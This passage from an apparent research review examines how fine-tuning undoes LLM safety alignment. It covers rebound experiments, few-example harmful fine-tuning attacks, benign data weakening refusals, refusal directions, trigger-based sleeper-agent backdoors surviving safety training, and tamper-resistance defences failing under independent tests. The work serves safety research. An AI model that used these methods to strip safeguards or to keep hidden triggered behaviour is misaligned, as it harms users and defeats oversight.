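Ji and colleagues use "resistance" for the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution. To test for it, they split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned a base model on it for one epoch, and saved a checkpoint after each part. They collected each checkpoint's responses to held-out prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses, which they call the forward path, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses, which they call the inverse path. They considered the path with the lower training loss easier.

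They used three base models (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B) and three datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and BeaverTails contains safe and unsafe answers to risky questions. With three pairs of checkpoints for each combination, this gave 27 comparisons. The inverse path had the lower loss in all of them, but the margin ranged from 30 per cent to almost nothing:

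| Base model and data | Checkpoints | Inverse loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama2-13B, BeaverTails | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama2-7B, TruthfulQA | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

The elasticity theorem does not predict this result. It describes how well a model fits old datasets as the volume of new data grows, and the experiment did not vary the volume of any of these datasets. Also, neither path leads to the pretrained model, because even the first checkpoint has had a third of the fine-tuning.

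The comparison also has a confound. When a model with distribution $q$ trains on responses from a distribution $p$, its expected loss at the start is

$$H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the responses are in themselves. Only the second term measures how far the model is from its target. Ji and colleagues point out that the first term is constant for a given dataset, but the two paths use different datasets. Suppose the first Llama2-7B checkpoint wrote responses with an entropy of 0.14 and the second with 0.18. The losses of 0.1589 and 0.2018 would then exceed the entropy by 0.019 and 0.022, and most of the difference between the paths would disappear. These entropies are made up, but a checkpoint early in fine-tuning could well write shorter or more repetitive answers.

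Going back might also be easier because the later checkpoint has already trained on everything that shaped the earlier one. To go forward, the earlier checkpoint has to imitate behaviour that came partly from data it has never seen. We would expect this asymmetry in any model that learns in sequence, whatever its pretraining.

### Positive data, then negative data

The second experiment tests for rebound, the claim that more deeply aligned models return to the pretraining distribution faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the models continued IMDb film reviews from their first two to eight tokens, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations. In the other, the models answered BeaverTails questions and a second model scored the answers for safety.

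Models trained on more positive data started with better scores, but their scores fell faster during the first few hundred negative examples. The decline then slowed and the scores levelled off, ending lower than those of models trained on less positive data.

A joint code predicts the opposite. For a sequential learner, the amount of supporting data should not matter unless it changes the description length of the reversal.

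Part of the result follows from the higher starting score. Suppose two models score 90 and 70, the negative data pull both towards 20, and each batch closes half the remaining gap. The models score 55 and 45 after one batch, and 37.5 and 32.5 after two. The better model falls faster and both level off, although nothing in the example pulls them back to their pretraining behaviour. But the better model never drops below the other, so the higher starting score alone cannot explain why the models with more positive data ended lower. They must also have closed a larger fraction of the gap with each batch. One possible reason is that a model trained on 10,000 positive reviews has also learned to write film reviews, which makes negative ones easier to learn.

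Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as resistance, because the model is by then close to its pretrained distribution. But a model trained on negative reviews should end up writing negative reviews, whatever the pretrained model wrote. The share of positive continuations also can't fall below zero, so the decline has to level off eventually.

### Variations on the rebound experiment

Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes:

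| Variation | Result | Relation to the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters | Larger models fell faster at first and more slowly later | No clear prediction, because model size affects every dataset's tree in the same way |
| TinyLlama checkpoints after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens | More pretraining led to a faster initial fall | The change in alignment should shrink as pretraining grows |
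| Earlier checkpoints, after 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens | The same trend, on film reviews | As above |
| DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning in the second stage | The same trends with model size and pretraining volume, on film reviews | The theorem does not distinguish between training methods |
| Negative data first, then positive | The same effect, again stronger in larger models | The effect does not depend on which behaviour counts as aligned |

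They also found the effect in Qwen1.5-72B, so it is not limited to small models.

The swapped run is the most informative of these because it shows that models moved quickly away from whatever they had learned most recently. If pretraining pulled models towards one kind of review, training in that direction should have looked different from training against it. The effect therefore does not seem specific to alignment, and may only show that fine-tuned models readily adapt to new data.

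Larger models might learn faster from a few examples, which would make them quicker to change in either direction. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) offer a different rival explanation for the pretraining result in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise damaged its predictions on web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

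Random noise contains no unsafe or negative text, so later TinyLlama checkpoints could change faster simply because they are more sensitive. The noise also damaged what the models had learned in pretraining, although elasticity theory predicts that this learning becomes more stable with more data. Evidence from larger models is mixed. Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining eventually worsened results after fine-tuning in OLMo-1B, but not in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

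Another problem with public checkpoints is that those from a single run differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of data, because developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on. Springer and colleagues avoided this in their small models by lowering the rate to zero by the end of pretraining, whatever its length, but the TinyLlama comparison did not have this control.

Starting fine-tuning can also cause a fast early drop. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss jumps at the start of fine-tuning, especially at high learning rates, and later falls below its initial value. If something similar happened when the negative training began, some of the initial damage would come from temporary instability.

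### Controls that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would have to vary one factor at a time:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards pretraining | Train on data that resemble neither the base model's behaviour nor the aligned behaviour | The model moves closer to the base model anyway |
| Distance from the new data | Match the models' output distributions before the negative stage, but vary how much positive data produced them | All models fall at the same rate |
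| Easier targets | Train an unrelated model on the responses of both checkpoints | The earlier checkpoint's responses give it a lower loss too |
| Learning-rate schedule | Pretrain for different lengths and lower the rate to zero each time | The effect of pretraining volume disappears |
| Model quality | Measure how fast each model learns an unrelated behaviour | Models that fall faster also learn the unrelated behaviour faster |

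The effects of distance and of a pull towards pretraining are hard to separate in the original experiments because the negative data and the base model lie in roughly the same direction from the aligned model. The learning-rate control would not rule out the possibility that models become more sensitive with more pretraining, so an experiment that varies the amount of pretraining should also measure how each model responds to the same amount of random noise.

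### Replications and a failed one

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran the closest replication in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using newer base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a constant learning rate and three random seeds. After training on safe answers, the models quickly returned to their original safety rate when they were trained on unsafe ones. The same happened when the models were trained first on harmful advice and then on good advice.

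But the fast return did not depend on how long the first stage lasted. This replicates the fragility but not the reported penalty for more alignment training, and it fits the prediction for a sequential learner.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a "rebound force". In the simplest case, where a response is a single token and responses do not affect one another, the force is

$$F = -S \sum_i a_i^2 + (1 - S) \sum_j b_j^2,$$

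where $S$ is the probability of an aligned response. The $a_i$ are the probabilities of the different aligned responses, given that the response is aligned, and the $b_j$ are the same for the rest. A negative force lowers $S$. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over ten options. If it always refuses with the same phrase, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it chooses evenly among ten phrases, the force is only −0.08.

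This force comes from the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, which is the difference between the model's current probabilities and those in the new data. Despite its name, the force does not pull the model towards its pretrained state, because the formula contains neither the base model's distribution nor the volume of pretraining data. In the single-phrase example, the force reaches zero when the model refuses about 9 per cent of the time, however often the pretrained model refused.

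The formula predicts that alignment should last longer when its training data is more varied. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe responses to the same harmful prompts: one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary safe answers, and safe answers in ten styles. Safety declined faster from the same starting level when the responses were less varied. The fixed refusal was the least durable even though it is the shortest of these rules to describe, so a rule that takes little information to store may also be easy to reverse.

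The same pattern appeared when the second stage used harmless Alpaca instructions, which don't contradict the safety training. But all the models had trained on Alpaca before the safety stage, to learn to follow instructions, so they may have been returning to that fine-tuning rather than to pretraining.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a fast reversal can depend on superficial features of the data. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice did not undo it.

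The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Any rebound experiment in which safe and unsafe answers differ in length needs the same check.

### Measuring the distance to the base model

A behaviour score alone cannot show that a model has returned to its pretrained distribution, because very different models can have the same score. A more direct measure is the KL divergence between the updated model's outputs and those of a reference, here the pretrained model. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains that the divergence from the updated model to the reference shows whether the updated model produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference, while the divergence in the other direction shows whether the old behaviours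 are still there.

Suppose a base model answers 80 per cent of harmful requests and declines the rest, and after a fine-tuning attack it answers all of them. The KL divergence from the attacked model to the base model is 0.32 bits. In the other direction it is infinite, because the attacked model never declines. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each model with the average of the two, and in this example it is about 0.11 bits. It is also symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit, which is partly why *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses it to compare base and fine-tuned models.

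A small enough divergence guarantees similar behaviour. *TMS* (2026) proves that if a score lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. With a divergence of 0.0002 nats over whole responses, the average score can change by at most 0.02. But divergences usually add up over many tokens, and above 0.5 nats the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the change. In *PG-SFT* (2026), a penalty cut the per-token divergence between the trained and base models from 0.0732 to 0.0431, but the trained model kept no more of its other capabilities than it did without the penalty.

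Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can return to its original state without its output distribution doing so. They chose checkpoints of Gemma-2-2B whose safety scores had returned to the original level, and measured how well the models still predicted the safe answers from the first stage of training. This measure is essentially the compression rate in elasticity theory. In one run, the base model needed 1.99 bits per token for these answers. Once the behaviour had fully reversed, the model needed 1.66 bits if it had received 128 steps of safety training, and 1.50 if it had received 1,024.

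The values did not return to the base model's in any task or run. Models with more training in the first stage also relearned the behaviour faster. The unsafe answers may have contributed to the better predictions, because they respond to similar prompts. Training a copy of the base model only on those answers would show how much they contributed.

Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment is a return to the base model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the base, instruction-tuned and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The base and misaligned models assigned similar probabilities to a harmful reply, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower probability. In the deeper layers, the misaligned model's activations also moved towards the base model's, along the line between the base and instruction-tuned models.

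This test cannot detect movement away from the line between the two models. A third model could be halfway back along that line and still be further from each of the two than they are from each other. Two models can also assign similar probabilities to the same harmful reply but differ on most other text.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned and pretrained models question by question. On 320 questions about harmful topics, all seven misaligned models had a typical harmlessness score significantly different from the pretrained model's. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, so the pretrained scores accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation. Different fine-tuning datasets also produced different patterns of harm, which would not happen if the models were simply returning to the same base model's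 behaviour.

The direction of the change can also vary by topic. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 213 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. On average, the fine-tuned models were riskier in many categories but safer on copyright.

### Why a return can still be cheap

Fine-tuning may suppress old behaviour without erasing what produced it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the other rules. But they could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

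Dividing the learning rate by ten made suppression take about ten times as many steps and forgetting about a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues found a similar difference between suppression and forgetting in a model that was trained on two languages and then on only one. They also showed, in a simplified linear model, that the first update is proportional to the difference between the new and old distributions. This supports the idea that distance between the distributions explains the fast early change.

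A larger change to the model's computation can bring old behaviour back without retraining. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that feeding a fine-tuned model its precursor's internal representations at an intermediate layer can reverse the trained behaviour, even though the remaining fine-tuned layers still produce the response. Someone who has both models can describe this reversal briefly, but fine-tuning has not made the model drift back towards its pretrained state.

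## How many examples it takes to undo alignment

In most published attacks, between ten and a few hundred harmful examples are enough to make an aligned model comply with most harmful requests. The number seems to depend little on how much refusal data the model was trained on. This fits the prediction for a sequential learner far better than the prediction for a joint code. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, which is harder to explain.

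### From ten examples to a few hundred

The best-known early counts come from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested each model on 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harm rate is the share graded 5.

| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
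|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The models went through the examples five times, which took 5 gradient steps for Llama-2 with ten examples. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues contrasted these numbers with the thousands or millions of data points used in safety training. They also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught the model to obey. These raised the harm rate from 0 to 87.3 per cent in GPT-3.5 and from 0 to 72.1 per cent in Llama-2.

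Newer open models are not much harder to attack. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of low-rank adapters trained for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Thirteen examples, one for each category of unsafe question, sharply increased unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, and the effect levelled off at about 65 examples. Gemma-2-9B resisted the same training even with 390 examples.

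In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 examples. The models then complied with 97 to 98 per cent of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Before the fine-tuning, one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had complied with about 10 per cent of a sample of 30 such requests.

The widest survey, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models and searched for the most damaging settings of each. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The survey scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. On every model, including the five with added defences, the most effective attack raised the average score above 0.74.

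### The amount of alignment data

Developers rarely publish how much safety data a chat model received, so Hsiung, Pang and colleagues aligned their own models for *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with different numbers of safety examples. They then fine-tuned these models again on 100 harmful examples, 52,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, or 16,000 chat summaries. The table shows the models' harmfulness scores. The models in the middle two rows were aligned with randomly chosen safety examples.

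| Safety examples | Before | After 100 harmful examples | After Alpaca | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 64.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Under a joint code, 100 harmful examples should make little difference to a model trained on 7,700 safety examples, but its score rose by 61 points, more than the 55-point rise in the model trained on 1,000. The model trained on 1,000 had less room to rise, since even the unaligned model reached only 75 per cent. A sharper test would be to count the harmful examples needed to bring each model to the same score.

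More safety data still helped a little. The models with 5,000 and 7,700 safety examples ended about 10 points below the unaligned one. They also ended lower after harmless training, but mostly because they had started lower. Training on Alpaca raised the scores by 35, 35 and 29 points, in order of increasing safety data, and training on the summaries raised them by 27, 30 and 26.

The same pattern appears when someone repairs a damaged model. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one safety example can fully restore alignment, regardless of how many harmful examples had removed it. We would expect this if a model's weights keep little record of how much data supported a behaviour.

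When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones and trained GPT-3.5 on both together, its harm rate rose only to 23.0 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for the harmful examples alone. The model now had to fit the data that supported refusal as well as the harmful examples.

### Model size, training method and similarity

Larger models have not proved more resistant so far. Hossain and colleagues attacked models of different sizes with 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. They call these results preliminary. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports no known rigorous study of how resistance changes with scale. A larger model has more room to store a refusal rule, but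 the instruction that turns the rule off need not be any longer.

The training method can matter more than the number of examples. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, IA3, which trains very few parameters, had little effect even with 390 examples. ORPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, did the most damage and was the only one of six methods that worked on Gemma-2. A count of examples therefore applies only to the model and method tested, and a model's resistance to one method doesn't show that it will resist others.

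Hsiung and colleagues suspected that guardrails are more fragile when later data resemble the alignment data. They aligned models on either the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later task or the 5,000 least similar. After training on Alpaca, the model aligned with the least similar examples scored 39.7 per cent, against 44.7 for the most similar. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the order reversed, with 69.7 for the least similar and 67.0 for the most similar. With 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse after Alpaca than either of the others, by 8 to 11 points, so gaps of this size may be partly noise. Dissimilar data helped most clearly, by about 10 points, when the researchers also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca training.

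The examples used in an attack do not have to resemble the requests that the model stops refusing. Tian and colleagues found that 300 general harmful examples weakened a coding model's refusal to write malicious code more than 300 examples about cybersecurity did.

### Damage from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5's harm rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent and Llama-2's from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent study. It fine-tuned eight chat models on 1,600 harmless examples for 200 steps, using five datasets and three random seeds. It counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives the results for six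 of the models when fine-tuned with adapters.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | Runs with weakened refusal | Harmful compliance after those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% |
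| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |

Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B did more damage, with harmful compliance of 53.5 to 84.4 per cent.

How much refusal weakened depended heavily on the content of the data. Across seven models, excluding a mixture-of-experts model, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 adapter runs, another general instruction dataset in 18, and coding instructions in 15. School mathematics from GSM8K and medical exam questions left refusals largely intact, except that GSM8K raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

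However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K also caused substantial damage in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' runs. The disagreement may come from training settings or chance. Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

A small amount of harmless data can undo alignment if its examples are very alike. Hsiung and colleagues took a model trained on 7,700 safety examples and fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples that closely resembled one another. Its harmfulness rose from 3.3 to 69.7 per cent, a slightly larger increase than 100 harmful examples caused. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which about 100 harmless examples severely weakened safety.

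The two-part code predicts that a behaviour survives neutral data if the model has spare capacity. These results contradict that prediction, unless instruction data are not neutral. In Alpaca every request gets an answer, so a model saves a few bits per example by making refusals less likely in general. None of the examples call for a refusal, so the model saves nothing by keeping the distinction between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Mathematics problems have a recognisable format, which can act as a cue and confine the change to similar problems. This would explain why GSM8K usually does less damage than Alpaca, but not why OLMo-2-13B is an exception.

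### What the counts say about reversal cost

Hsiung and colleagues' experiment largely supports the prediction that the number of contrary examples needed to undo a behaviour does not depend on how much data taught it. Explaining why so few examples are needed by saying that reversing the behaviour takes few bits risks being circular, because the main evidence that it takes few bits is that a few examples are enough. A proper test would require measuring the number of bits separately from the number of examples an attack needs.

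The attack studies described here report numbers of examples and training steps, and harm rates, rather than bits. *TamperTest* tracks safety throughout an attack and combines the results into one score, the tamper resistance integral. But that score measures how a model behaves under one chosen course of training, so it doesn't rule out a shorter description of the reversal.

We can use the attacks to estimate an upper bound on the reversal length. Suppose each of the ten examples in the 2023 attack had 200 tokens, including the request. At 2.5 bits per token, the dataset would take about 5,000 bits, and a short training script might take a few thousand more. The reversal length for Llama-2 would then be at most about 10,000 bits at a harm rate of 50 per cent. With 50 examples and a harm rate of 80 per cent, it would be at most about 30,000 bits. These figures depend on the assumed length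 of the examples, but they are far below the millions of bits in even a small adapter. They are also close to the 4,358 bits that raised a pretrained Olmo model to 72 per cent on school mathematics, which is consistent with answering harmful requests being another capability that a short program can elicit.

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that post-training makes a model only a little harder to turn harmful. After the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama family, the post-trained versions ended up slightly more harmful than the base models, apparently because they gave better answers.

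### Why a small change may be enough

An aligned model has to recognise a harmful request and then refuse it. If an attack only has to break the link between recognising and refusing, its description can be much shorter than a description of the whole behaviour.

Cao and colleagues looked for this in the models' internal states. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each aligned model, then applied the same probe unchanged after fine-tuning. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. Cao and colleagues measured the separation between the two groups as the difference between their average probe scores divided by the spread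 of the scores. In models with weakened refusals, the separation at this token was typically 38 per cent of its original value, compared with 87 per cent in the others.

Some change at that position is expected, because every fine-tuning run trains the model on how to begin an answer. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for request length. Its accuracy also fell somewhat there, but it tracked refusal much less closely. The probes show that the model still contains the information about harm, but not that it uses that information.

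The location of the change fits the idea that alignment is shallow, meaning it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that begins with "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" usually complies. Safety training can therefore achieve much of its effect by changing the opening, and an attack can undo that effect by changing the opening again. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Safe Data* that attackers who supply the start of a compliant answer generally succeed more often than those who only manipulate the request. This concern is one reason they study how to teach safety during pretraining.

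Fine-tuning can evidently change what follows a refusal as well as whether the model starts with one. After an attack, Tian and colleagues examined 110 harmful requests, each with at least a 30 per cent probability of an initial refusal. The model gave a harmful continuation in 83 cases, including 22 of the 32 where that probability was above 90 per cent. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a published attack that gets past defences that protect only the first tokens.

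Another possible reason that few examples can undo alignment is that refusal may depend on a single direction in the model's activation space. At each token, a model's internal state is a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Arditi and others, as described by Cao and colleagues, defined the refusal direction as the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests. When Tian and colleagues shifted a model's states one way along a direction related to refusal, its compliance with 30 harmful requests rose from about 10 to 63 per cent.

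If a state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, one direction takes about 65,000 bits to store, compared with 48 million for the smallest Llama 3 adapter. Installing refusals may be just as simple. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to make a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model safe without losing its reasoning ability. *Safety at One Shot* attributes its single-example repair to the low rank of the safety gradient, which means the update needs only a few directions. A behaviour that takes so little information to add may also take little to remove, but a low rank does not prove this, because the removal could require a different change.

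### Behaviours that wait for a trigger

Some behaviours survive training meant to remove them. In the best-known case, the 2024 sleeper agents study, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the bad behaviour survived later safety training.

The exception clause from the two-part code explains how this is possible. If the safety data never contain the trigger, removing the hidden behaviour saves no bits. The behaviour lasts because no data contradict it, and it could still be easy to remove for someone who knew the trigger.

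Qi and colleagues tested the first half of this argument in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples that included a trigger and 100 refusals that did not. The harm rate was 63.3 per cent with the trigger and 4.2 per cent without it, close to the original model's 1.8 per cent. The model had learned a rule and an exception from 200 examples. Because the model was trained on both together, the experiment shows that they can coexist, but not how long the exception would last under further training.

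### Training models to resist tampering

Several research groups have tried to make alignment harder to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates attacks during training and searches for weights that withstand them. TAR's developers describe it as the first method to stay robust under their red-teaming tests, and claim it resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

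Independent tests were less encouraging. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack used to test RepNoise with the original code and settings, but shuffled the data and ran it five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Changing the random seed was also enough to make TAR fail, though the version they tested was meant to remove knowledge about biological weapons, not to preserve refusals.

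Hossain and colleagues tested TAR on refusals. The version its developers released lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's score on general knowledge and reasoning fell from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because it stopped following the answer format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others. They also cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands of steps, while outside tests have shown resistance to several hundred at most.

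Defences can help against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of its data harmful. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned against that attack, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested. These methods may make it harder for a careless user or a limited attacker to undo alignment, but a determined attacker needs to find only one easy way to do it.

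### Why narrow training can spread

A two-part code gives a simple explanation of emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated questions. Suppose the rule "give bad advice" takes 100 bits to describe and the restriction "only about money" takes another 60. If all the training examples concern money, adding the restriction doesn't shorten their encoding, so the broad rule gives the shorter total code.

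Some evidence fits this. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions. They also varied the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice, and found that no schedule let the model fit the advice equally well while behaving substantially better elsewhere. However, they tried only two families of schedules, and all the runs may have ended in the same kind of solution for reasons unrelated to its description length.

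Other results suggest that the spread is more gradual than a single broad rule would imply. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activation space. After training, prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates the link for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups and chose the layer with the strongest correlation.

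The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. Models trained on bad medical and financial advice changed in similar directions, but a model trained on insecure code changed in an almost unrelated one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. There seems to be no single mechanism by which all these datasets cause misalignment.

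A model can also learn the narrow skill before it becomes broadly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly in the largest ones. One model trained on insecure code had learned the task by step 8 and was still aligned, but was broadly misaligned by step 40. If the broad rule were always the easiest way to fit the data, it should have appeared by step 8.

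Adding examples of good advice on other subjects would be one way to test whether the missing restriction is the cause. Under the two-part code, the restriction would then save bits. If it saved 2 bits per example, just over 30 examples would offset the bits needed to state it, and the narrow rule would give the shorter total code.

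## Replay, spare capacity and forgetting

Replay mixes earlier training data, or samples that imitate it, into later training. It protects general knowledge well. In small models, fine-tuning data that includes just 1 per cent pretraining text prevents most forgetting, unless the model has almost no spare capacity. Safety examples, usually 3 to 10 per cent of the data, can similarly protect aligned behaviour when the rest of the data is harmless. The same shares help much less when the rest is harmful, and an attacker can leave the safety examples out.

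### What replay changes in the sum

A sequential learner forgets easily because the old examples no longer enter its sum, and replay puts some of them back. In the earlier example, a rule saves $s = 2$ bits on each supporting example, adds $c = 2$ bits to each contrary one, and has a reversal cost of $R = 100$ bits. If a developer replays $r$ old examples alongside $m$ contrary ones, removing the rule pays only when

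$$mc > R + rs.$$

Without replay, about 50 contrary examples are enough. The number rises to 1,050 if the developer replays 1,000 of the 10,000 old examples, and to 10,050 if the developer replays all of them, which is close to the 9,500 required under a joint code. Replay therefore makes a sequential learner behave more like a joint code.

In a long training run, the reversal cost matters less and less, because the learner pays it only once. What counts is the share $p$ of replayed examples in the mixture. Removing the rule then pays if

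$$(1-p)\,c > p\,s.$$

When replayed examples make up 1 per cent of the training data, replay protects the rule only if losing the rule adds at least 99 times as many bits to the description of a replayed example as it removes from that of a new one. The required ratio falls to about 32 at 3 per cent, 9 at 10 per cent and 1 at 50 per cent. A small share should therefore be enough when the new data barely conflict with the old behaviour, but not when they contradict it directly. The calculation assumes that the model cannot learn an exception that fits both kinds of data.

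### A law for forgetting

The most systematic measurements come from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on roughly 100 tokens of web text per parameter, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, computer code and emails. The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and pretraining text made up 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5 per cent of the mixture. For each run, they selected the checkpoint that best predicted new text of the kind used for fine-tuning, and measured its loss on pretraining text.

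One formula fits the results well:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

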